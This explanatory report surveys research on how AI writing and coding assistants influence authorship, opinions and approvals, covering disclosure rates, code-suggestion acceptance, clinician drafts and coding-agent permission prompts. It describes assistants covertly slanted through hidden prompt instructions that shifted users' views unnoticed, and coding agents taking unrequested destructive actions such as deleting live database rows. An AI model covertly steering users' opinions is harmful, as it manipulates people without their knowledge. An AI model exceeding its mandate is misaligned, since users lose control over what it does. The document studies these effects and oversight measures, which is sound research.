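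Whether researchers disclose AI use in published work depends heavily on whether anyone asks. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found statements of AI use in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025, concentrated in the journals of Elsevier, a large scientific publisher that asks authors for a separate declaration. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found such statements in 64% of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and 40% of papers at the language-processing conference EMNLP. But 95 of the ICLR submissions carried the same statement word for word, including a declaration that the authors had developed all the ideas themselves. The statement may be true of any given paper, but the identical wording is little evidence that the authors tried to remember what they had contributed.

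Authors also choose how much to reveal. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often saw disclosure as an honour system, because nobody checks. One planned to "keep it high level", and another would mention AI only if the use was substantial.

### How others divide credit and blame

One reason for this caution is that people rated content as less valuable and less authentic when it carried an AI label, in several studies that Fang and colleagues cite. Another is the asymmetry between credit and blame that *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes, with observers often quick to hold users accountable for harm from AI output. A clerk who discloses the model's help may therefore lose credit for a generous refund but still be blamed for an unauthorised one.

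Observers also look at who carried out the act. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to do it by hacking banks. Another scenario reverses the roles. Participants assigned more causality and blame to whichever party did the hacking. But that party had also chosen the crime, so the result doesn't show how observers would judge someone who only carries out a model's idea, such as the clerk who sends the model's refund promise.

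*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that disclosure can show that AI was involved without showing who understands the result and stands behind it.

### Forms filled in after the work

Suppose the lamp shop asks a clerk to declare, a week later, where the ideas in 400 messages came from. There are 100 messages of each kind in the memory experiment's table, the clerk recognises them all, and the experiment's rates apply. The AI supplied 200 of the ideas. The clerk would correctly credit it with about 117 of these and claim the other 83. The clerk would also credit the AI with about 44 of the clerk's own ideas, bringing the total credited to the AI to about 161.

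The total is only about a fifth too low because the mistakes partly cancel, but more than a quarter of the entries that name the AI are wrong. For wording, the same calculation gives 199 sentences credited to the AI, when the true number is 200, and about 30 of the 199 are credited wrongly. An honest clerk's form could give the manager a fair idea of how much the shop relies on AI, especially for wording, but it would be poor evidence of who first thought of a particular refund.

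In the University of Bayreuth's press release on the experiment, *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose the details of their AI use from memory, and recommends documenting the work from the start. This record can be brief. For example, a clerk could write "apology only" before opening the writing tool, to record what they intended while they still knew it. Letting people check their saved chats before they fill in the form should also help, since participants in the experiment could not do this.

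Judging by the postcard studies, people would probably report more if the form gave them a list of specific uses to tick instead of an empty box. The list should include "I don't remember", because otherwise people who are unsure have to declare a guess as fact. If a log later contradicts the form, the employer shouldn't assume that the clerk lied. People in the experiment claimed as their own most of the chatbot's ideas that they had reworded, even though they had nothing to gain from it.

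## Experiments on how suggestions change opinions and choices

A sentence that someone typed unaided usually counts as theirs in logs, code records and people's memories. That can be correct about who wrote the words but leave out the model's influence on them. Suppose the lamp shop's clerk dismisses the model's offer of a refund, but now feels that a bare apology looks mean, and types a promise of a replacement lamp. The model supplied none of those words and never mentioned a replacement, but without its suggestion the clerk might only have apologised.

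Removing the model's words from a message therefore doesn't show what the clerk wanted to say before seeing the model's suggestions. To find out whether suggestions change what people want to say, researchers have to compare people who saw them with similar people who didn't.

### An assistant with an opinion

This line of research goes back to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A random third wrote alone, another third had an inline assistant that argued social media is good, and the rest had one that argued it is bad. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, and the researchers slanted them by adding hidden instructions to the prompt.

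Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explained only part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the opinions in the posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

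In a later survey of participants' own opinions, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect, but the whole task took only about six minutes on average. Jakesch's team found the same pattern with a second topic, according to Technology Networks' *Using AI Can Shift Your Opinion*.

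Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those who shared its view, and 30% of those who didn't, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a position may stick to it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand. The assistants had influenced those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, about two thirds of the assistants' effect on current opinions. So people may forget where an idea came from and also misremember what they thought before they saw it. If the shop asks the clerk a week later what they meant to say before seeing the suggestion, the answer may reflect the suggestion.

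### People who accepted nothing

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

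In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without assistance. Everyone later answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

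People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so learning the arguments doesn't explain the whole shift. The preprint's abstract partly attributed the difference to people working the model's views into their own writing. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reprints the published abstract, which drops that explanation and states only that easier access to the biased information can't account for the full effect. The more cautious wording seems right, because people read the list before they started but saw the suggestions whenever they paused to think, and this difference in timing may also have contributed.

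About 30% of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* also reports. A log would correctly show that these people typed their whole essays, and a measure based on accepted text would put the model's contribution at zero.

This result is weaker evidence than the main one. The researchers randomly assigned who saw suggestions, but participants chose whether to accept any, so those who refused them all may already have differed from the people writing alone. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If the same was true here, the refusers probably started further from the assistant's position than the average participant, and the comparison would understate how far they moved. But they could also have differed in other ways.

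The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, while people who wrote alone showed no such shift.

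The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. About three quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, so at most about a quarter recognised the slant. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that pop-up notices, including one that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, also did not reliably change how often 669 writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. General warnings may not help much because writers can't tell from them which of their thoughts to distrust.

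### Suggested topics in self-written text

Bhat and colleagues looked for the model's influence in the words people typed themselves. They used a language model to sort the suggestions and essays from 1,291 sessions of the 2023 experiment into 20 topics, such as loneliness and global connection. The odds that an essay covered a topic were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. For text the writers had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For example, if 20% of people would write about loneliness in their own words without seeing a suggestion on it, about 29% would do so after seeing one.

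Part of this link probably reflects the writer's influence on the suggestions. The model continues whatever the writer has started, so someone already writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". Comparing the randomly assigned groups provides firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, but that comparison counts the suggested text they accepted.

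Their interviews show how a rejected suggestion can still affect what people write. One participant turned down a suggestion and then wanted to put their own "spin" on it. Two others disliked what the assistant proposed and wrote counterarguments, so the words and opinions were their own but the subject came from the assistant. Such reactions can also push people away from the view the assistant favours, so an average shift towards that view may hide some shifts away from it.

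Assisted writers were also exposed to the suggestions much more than the accepted text implies. On average, they took about 31% of their essays from the model, but they had a suggestion on the screen for about 110 of their roughly 250 seconds.

### Influence after the assistance ends

If people learn from a model's suggestions, the model could also influence work they do without it. The two main experiments on this used classification and perception tasks, not writing.

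*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) had people judge whether images of tissue contained more dark or more light cells, supposedly to diagnose a disease. For some participants, a pretend AI labelled each image. Its labels were correct except on images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always got wrong. In one experiment, 199 people judged 60 images, either with or without the labels, and then everyone judged 25 more without them. On the 40/60 images in the second part, people who had worked with the AI were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. They also leaned further towards the AI's mistake on evenly split images, which the AI had never labelled.

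In another experiment, 197 people did both parts in different orders. The table gives their error rates on the 40/60 images.

| Order of work | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

The first group made almost as many errors after the AI was removed. The second group had shown that they could do the task, but this did not visibly protect them once the wrong labels appeared. About 81% of the participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

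In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people judge whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. For each set, participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI that called about 65% of sets sad, and could then change theirs. The share of sets they called sad in their first answers rose from 49.9% before they worked with the AI to 61.4% in the last of six blocks with it. Copying can't explain this rise, because participants gave their first answers before they saw the AI's answer for that set.

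In a separate task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their own estimates about as much as a biased one distorted them, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the drift lasts, and Vicente and Matute tested people in the same session. Judging dots or faces for a few minutes is also very different from choosing what to say to a customer. If something similar happens in writing, though, a clerk who has used the shop's tool for months might offer refunds by habit on a day when the tool is switched off. The log for that day would correctly show that the model made no suggestions, so it would not reveal the model's earlier influence.

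### What a comparison group can measure

None of these effects is visible in a single session, because nobody can observe what the same person would have written without the suggestions. Asking people whether the suggestions influenced them doesn't help if most are unaware of the influence. Measuring opinions before and after isn't enough on its own either, since people may change their minds while writing about a subject or reading the news. A randomly chosen group that writes without assistance shows how much opinions would have changed anyway.

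The result is an average, so it can't be used to identify which people changed their minds. In the 2023 survey, 45 in every 100 people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 in every 100 who wrote alone. If the assistant turned nobody against social media, it persuaded 10 of those 45 people, or 22%, and the other 35 would have given the same answer without it. If it turned some people against social media, it must have persuaded more than 10 to produce the same difference.

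The lamp shop could test its own tool this way by switching off suggestions for a random half of its clerks for a month and comparing how often the two groups promise refunds. It should randomize by clerk rather than by message, because a clerk who has picked up the habit of promising refunds from the tool might carry it over to messages without suggestions. If clerks promised refunds in 30% of messages with the tool and 20% without it, the manager would know that the tool was raising the number of promises by half. That would be a good reason to change the tool's instructions, but it wouldn't show whether a particular clerk had meant to offer a particular refund.

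### Recording a position first

For a single writer, the closest substitute for a comparison group is a record of the writer's position before the suggestions appear. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* collected a thorough record by having writers rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, list at least two reasons, and write their own paragraph before seeing the AI's.

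Comparing the two versions shows what changed for that writer. On average, readers who didn't know about the AI rated the same people's views 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in the AI version, and rated the people 7.8 points more confident. The writers had edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. These ratings measure the impression a text gives, so writers who wanted to know whether their own opinion had changed would have to rate their agreement again afterwards. Even then, a small difference between their two ratings could be chance.

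A writer could also make their own comparison group by switching suggestions on for a random half of many similar documents and stating a position before writing each one. Comparing the two halves would estimate the tool's average effect on that writer, but would underestimate it if influence carried over from one document to the next.

Asking for a position first can change what people write, which is why Jakesch and colleagues avoided it. This effect is a drawback in an experiment, but it could be useful at work if it makes the clerk more likely to stick to "apology only". The protection is probably limited, because writers in the political study usually preferred the AI's version even after putting their view into their own words, and practice alone did not protect Vicente and Matute's participants.

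Mor Naaman, who worked on both of the main writing experiments, told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before using AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine." The note shows that the idea came before that session's suggestions, but earlier sessions may still have influenced it. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, earlier trials shifted even the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer.

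### Planted slants, short tasks and ordinary persuasion

Both main writing experiments used assistants designed to argue for one side. In 2023, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended view. Most commercial tools are probably less one-sided, so the size of these shifts is a poor guide to the effect of everyday use. A deliberate slant makes the influence easier to detect, because researchers know in advance which way opinions should move.

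Ordinary models also change what people write. The political study used Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without instructing them to take a side, and writers still came across as more extreme. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) compared 118 people in India and the United States and found that AI suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western writing styles. But neither result shows that an ordinary assistant changes its users' opinions. Jakesch and colleagues point out that people use real tools repeatedly, so a weak slant might add up over time, which is plausible but can't be tested in a single session.

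The tasks were also short, and the 2023 participants were paid online volunteers, six in ten of whom leaned liberal. People might resist more when their reputation or job depends on the text. The smaller effect among slower writers fits that expectation, but the researchers did not assign writing speed, so slower writers may have differed in other ways. Many people already have firm views on the death penalty, one of the 2026 topics, so that experiment partly addresses the concern that suggestions change only mild opinions. Neither experiment shows whether the new opinions last for weeks.

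A more basic objection is that editors, colleagues and books change people's minds all the time, and nobody says that a writer's opinions belong to the last book they read. Search engines can change minds too. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, slanted results raised the number of people choosing the favoured answer from 135 to 159. An opinion that someone takes from a suggestion and then holds is theirs in the same sense as one taken from a book. The experiments provide evidence about where the opinion came from. A manager who wants to know why refund promises have increased needs to know this, even if every clerk now sincerely believes in refunds.

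It is less clear whether AI influences people more than other people do. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the AI with human partners, participants' own judgements did not drift. But the human answers were less biased, with about 55% of sets called sad. When they presented the same human answers as an AI's, participants' judgements did drift, from 49.0% to 54.6%, so part of the effect came from the AI label. Neither of the main writing experiments included a human co-writer who argued for the same side, so they can't show whether one would have influenced people as much.

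## Usage data on accepting, editing and approving

If people accept most of what a model proposes, much of the model's influence reaches the finished work. Records from tools in everyday use are better evidence of how much people accept than experiments are, because in experiments the researchers choose the tool and the task. In these records, the acceptance rate depends on what the model is proposing. Users of one coding agent approve nearly every request to take an action, but programmers turn down most inline suggestions, and clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused.

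### Inline code

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 inline suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company over six months. The developers rejected most of them, and the study's test results imply that they accepted about one in ten of the most recent fifth of the suggestions.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict each decision before the suggestion appeared. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its inputs were the recent history of the developer and the project and the version of the code editor, but not the suggested code. The editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate mattered most. Accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points without the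 editor version and by 3.9 points without the past acceptance rate.

A developer's high acceptance rate may reflect good judgement rather than habit, since someone who mostly writes routine code may get good suggestions week after week. The editor version is also hard to interpret, because it stands in for the version of the model, which the company kept confidential. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions, which the company attributes to the model falling behind as code libraries changed. Jiang and colleagues consider the match between a suggestion and the developer's intent the most critical factor, but it can't be observed when the suggestion appears.

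Acceptance rates of about a third are common elsewhere. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that developers at the software company ZoomInfo accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines, so the accepted suggestions must have been shorter than average. At Meta, engineers accepted 22% of suggestions, which supplied 8% of the code they typed, according to *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023). Meta counted only suggestions shown for at least three quarters of a second, and including briefer ones would presumably lower the rate.

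Individual rates also vary widely around the average, ranging from 14% to 61% among the 21 programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a laboratory study.

The acceptance rate also depends on when a tool offers its suggestions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a tool that held back suggestions a developer would probably ignore, judging by their typing and other activity. Acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the tool made about 35% fewer requests to the model. Removing those requests can't explain the whole rise. Even if developers would have accepted none of the suggestions removed, the rate would have risen only to 28% (18.4 accepted out of every 65 remaining requests). The tool had only nine regular users, so a change in their work or habits could account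 for the rest.

### What happens after acceptance

An acceptance rate measures how often programmers press the key to accept a suggestion. A programmer may press it before deciding whether to keep the code, because code can be easier to judge once it is in the file and ready to run. Suppose three programmers at the lamp shop, Asha, Ben and Carla, each see 100 suggestions.

| | Asha | Ben | Carla |
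|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Accepted, then deleted | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| Accepted, then largely rewritten | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Accepted and kept with few changes | 24 | 6 | 6 |

Asha and Ben both have an acceptance rate of 30%, but Asha kept four times as many suggestions as Ben. Ben and Carla kept the same number, although Ben's acceptance rate is three times Carla's. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would think Ben relies on the model as much as Asha does.

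*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users of Ansible Lightspeed, which writes code for automating computer systems, accepted 65.9% of its suggestions. The rate drops to 49.1% when it excludes suggestions that users accepted but then deleted or heavily changed.

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) logged how 55 programming students responded to suggestions shown one line at a time. On average, a student accepted 18.4 suggestions unchanged, accepted and then modified 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. The paper counts modified suggestions as rejected, which gives an acceptance rate of about 25%. Counting every suggestion that students initially accepted raises the rate to about 50%. Some students typed out suggestions letter by letter instead of pressing Tab, and the paper counts this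 typing as acceptance.

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) traced what happened to 5,831 suggestions that 1,141 professional developers had accepted. The developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion. Most suggestions ended up either nearly intact or gone. The sample covers only suggestions whose edits the researchers could trace, so it probably underrepresents those that nobody touched again, and the 31% can't be applied to all accepted code.

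In 56% of the edited versions, the developer changed what the code did. Such edits are better evidence of what the developer wanted than code kept unchanged, as with the lamp shop's refund check.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that tuning Copilot for acceptance alone could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. So GitHub now also tracks how many of the accepted characters users keep.

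Developers' own reports of how much they edit may be unreliable. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), half of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had not changed how often they edited their code. In the usage logs, however, AI users' deletions rose by about 102 a month, compared with 7.6 for non-users. Some of the deleted code may have been the developers' own, so deletions don't directly measure how much AI code they discard.

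People who hand whole tasks to agents also often correct or reject the results. In the public coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, and developers deleted 29.8%. In 45.7% of turns, as labelled by a language model, the developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

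### Permission prompts and plans

Approval rates are much higher for an agent's individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

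Many users have also chosen to see fewer permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. That figure includes anyone who has done either even once, so it doesn't mean most users normally work without prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

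These choices leave some actions out of the 97%. A session that bypasses permissions produces no prompts to count, and a standing rule that allows a command removes requests that the user would probably have approved. The share of all agent actions that go ahead without an objection is therefore probably above 97%. The rise from 93% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful, agents may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of actions that trigger a prompt may have changed.

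Anthropic published the newer figures to explain why it was making auto mode, an automated check that replaces most prompts, the default. It argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve prompts without reading them. This interpretation supports the company's own product, although Anthropic also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users may reject a plan only to ask for a better one. If they send back every plan they reject until they get one they like, a 39% rejection rate means an average of 1/0.61, or about 1.6, versions for each plan they approve. Some users may be working out what they want as they read. In that case, rejecting a plan is part of forming an intention, and the plan they finally approve contains ideas from both the user and the model.

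### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

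If the grading is right, the 6.3% shows that an approval step can let through serious actions the user never requested.

But the comparison can't show that auto mode caused the lower figure, because Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. For example, developers who work on live systems may prefer manual approval because mistakes there are serious, and their sessions would contain more serious harm in either mode.

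Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes appear to differ. Suppose that 63 of every 100,000 sessions involve serious harm in both modes, and that the safety systems flag all of them. Suppose they also flag 937 harmless sessions with manual approval and 2,562 in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and give more occasions for a flag. The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would then be 63/1,000, or 6.3%, with manual approval and 63/2,625, or 2.4%, in auto mode, matching the published percentages.

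To find out whether the mode makes a difference, the company would have to assign it at random and look for harm in a sample of all sessions.

### Drafted replies to patients

Several large US health systems have tried tools that draft replies to patients' messages. The clinician can edit the draft or write a reply from scratch. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts, including several pilots in real clinics. In one pilot, staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, the average usage rate was 20%.

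In a pilot that began with 27 physicians, use was 17.5%, and it rose to 35.8% in a follow-up after 17 nurses joined. The nurses may account for part of the rise, since nurses in the pilot with 12% use were more likely than doctors to recommend the tool. In the pilot that began with physicians, only 2.6% of drafts went out with minimal or no edits.

A further pilot found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took about as long to reply and wrote longer replies. In the examples from that pilot, they kept the draft's pleasantries but changed the substance, so the physicians decided what to tell the patient even though the model supplied some of the words.

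Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 35 studies of AI-drafted replies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. In the real-world pilots among them, clinicians used few of the drafts, the drafts almost always needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. Most of these pilots used GPT-4, so clinicians might use more of the drafts from current models.

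*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much clinicians would need to edit drafts from newer models. The researchers started with 146,000 conversations in which a clinician had answered a patient. They set aside 144,000 for training models and built their tests from the other 2,000. A model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated what the clinician would have to add and delete. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes this as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but clinicians never used the drafts with patients.

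By this measure, the best drafts would reduce editing by about a quarter. On a set of partly synthetic messages, the best commercial model's drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies.

Clinicians may edit even a competent draft because they disagree about what to tell a patient. Using a different clinician's reply as the draft would have reduced editing by only 24%. The models' drafts also had a clear weakness in asking about symptoms. Without special guidance, 2% of the smaller models' drafts included a question about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

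A clinician who already knows what to ask loses little by ignoring a draft. Tim Burdick, a physician and one of the study's researchers, thinks that changing 75% of a draft may take more time and energy than writing the reply from scratch. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when clinicians need to edit less than 30% of the content.

### Why the rates differ

The table compares the situations in which people make these decisions. No study varied the conditions one at a time, so the explanations below are plausible but untested.

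| What the model proposes | Share accepted | How often it appears | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few words or lines of code | About 10–35% in most of these deployments | Often, when the programmer pauses | The programmer keeps typing |
| One action by an agent | 97% | Dozens or hundreds of times a day | The agent stops or tries another way |
| An agent's plan | 61% | Usually once, before the work starts | The agent revises the plan |
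| A reply to a patient | 12–36% in the pilots | Once per message | The clinician writes the reply |

The easiest way to handle an inline suggestion is to ignore it, which rejects it. A permission prompt holds up the work until the user answers, so the easiest response is to approve it.

Checking a proposal can also take more work than its length suggests. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` is short, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). To check it properly, the user would have to read the file. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts show only a raw command on one line, which gives users less to judge by than a plan or a preview of file changes.

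*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports it examined. Some users turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is very small and the behaviour self-reported, but it suggests that permission to repeat an action may reflect a wish to stop being interrupted.

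Much of the gap in approval rates between plans and prompts could arise because a plan contains many steps. If a user has a 97% chance of being content with each step, independently of the others, and rejects a plan when not content with every step, the chance of approving a 16-step plan is 0.97^16, or 61%. This happens to match the figure for Claude Code. Users may well read plans more carefully than commands, but the two rates alone don't prove it.

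People also expect different things from proposed commands and inline suggestions. A command usually serves a task that the user has just assigned, and many commands only run tests or look something up. An inline suggestion is a guess at what the programmer was about to type, and it can be good code that does something other than what the programmer intended.

The same person may set different standards for different tasks. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' permission decisions depended on how risky and far-reaching an action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. Trust and time pressure affected how closely they checked the agent's actions. An overall approval rate combines decisions about actions on a disposable test copy with decisions about actions on a shop's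 live customer records.

### Habit or correct judgement

Suppose an agent asks two developers at the lamp shop to approve the same 1,000 commands, 30 of which a fully informed developer would refuse. One developer checks everything and refuses exactly those 30. The other reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, which on average stops about one of the bad commands. Both approve 97% of the commands.

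A high approval rate can occur with careful review, if nearly all the actions are safe and the user refuses the few that aren't, or with almost no review. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also recommend separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, a developer who clicks "always allow" after approving ten test runs has permitted later commands that they haven't seen and may not want.

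Low rates have the same ambiguity. A clinician who ignores 80% of drafts may have read each one and judged it inadequate, or may have stopped opening them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which proposals were bad. They can plant the errors themselves, as they did in a trial with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code and a simulation with physicians.

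## Tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that researchers deliberately put into a suggestion to see whether the reviewer catches it. For example, the two lamp-shop developers each refuse 3% of an agent's commands, one after checking every command and the other at random. If the manager adds 20 commands that no informed developer would approve, the careful developer refuses all 20, and the other refuses fewer than one on average.

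Planted errors also make approval easier to interpret. Someone who approves a good sentence may have meant to say it anyway. But hardly any physician means to get a medicine's name wrong, so if that error survives review, the physician has approved something they did not intend.

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of good suggestions the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. A low catch rate is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may not have read the suggestion, or may have read it carefully without seeing the error.

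### Physicians and faulty drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error the bias can lead to: commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them to.

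In the review's clearest example, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These drops combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm.

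Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with written drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
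- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four.

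Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A log would show their edits, which someone could easily take as evidence of a thorough review.

Afterwards, 15 of the physicians (75%) said the drafts were safe to use, although at least 14 of those 15 had sent a message with an error in it. Their answer had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but it shows that reviewers' opinions of a tool are poor evidence of how well they check its output.

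The study was small and used fictitious patients. It had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. Clinicians in the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed didn't use most drafts, so fewer faulty drafts might reach real patients than these rates suggest.

### One dangerous command in a long session

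Anthropic published a much larger test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The other 86% approved it, a rate not far below the 97% for all permission prompts in ordinary use, although those figures come from different people. Auto mode, the company's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped, which gives the following counts:

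| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed every command in addition to auto mode, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so people who review this way add almost no protection beyond auto mode.

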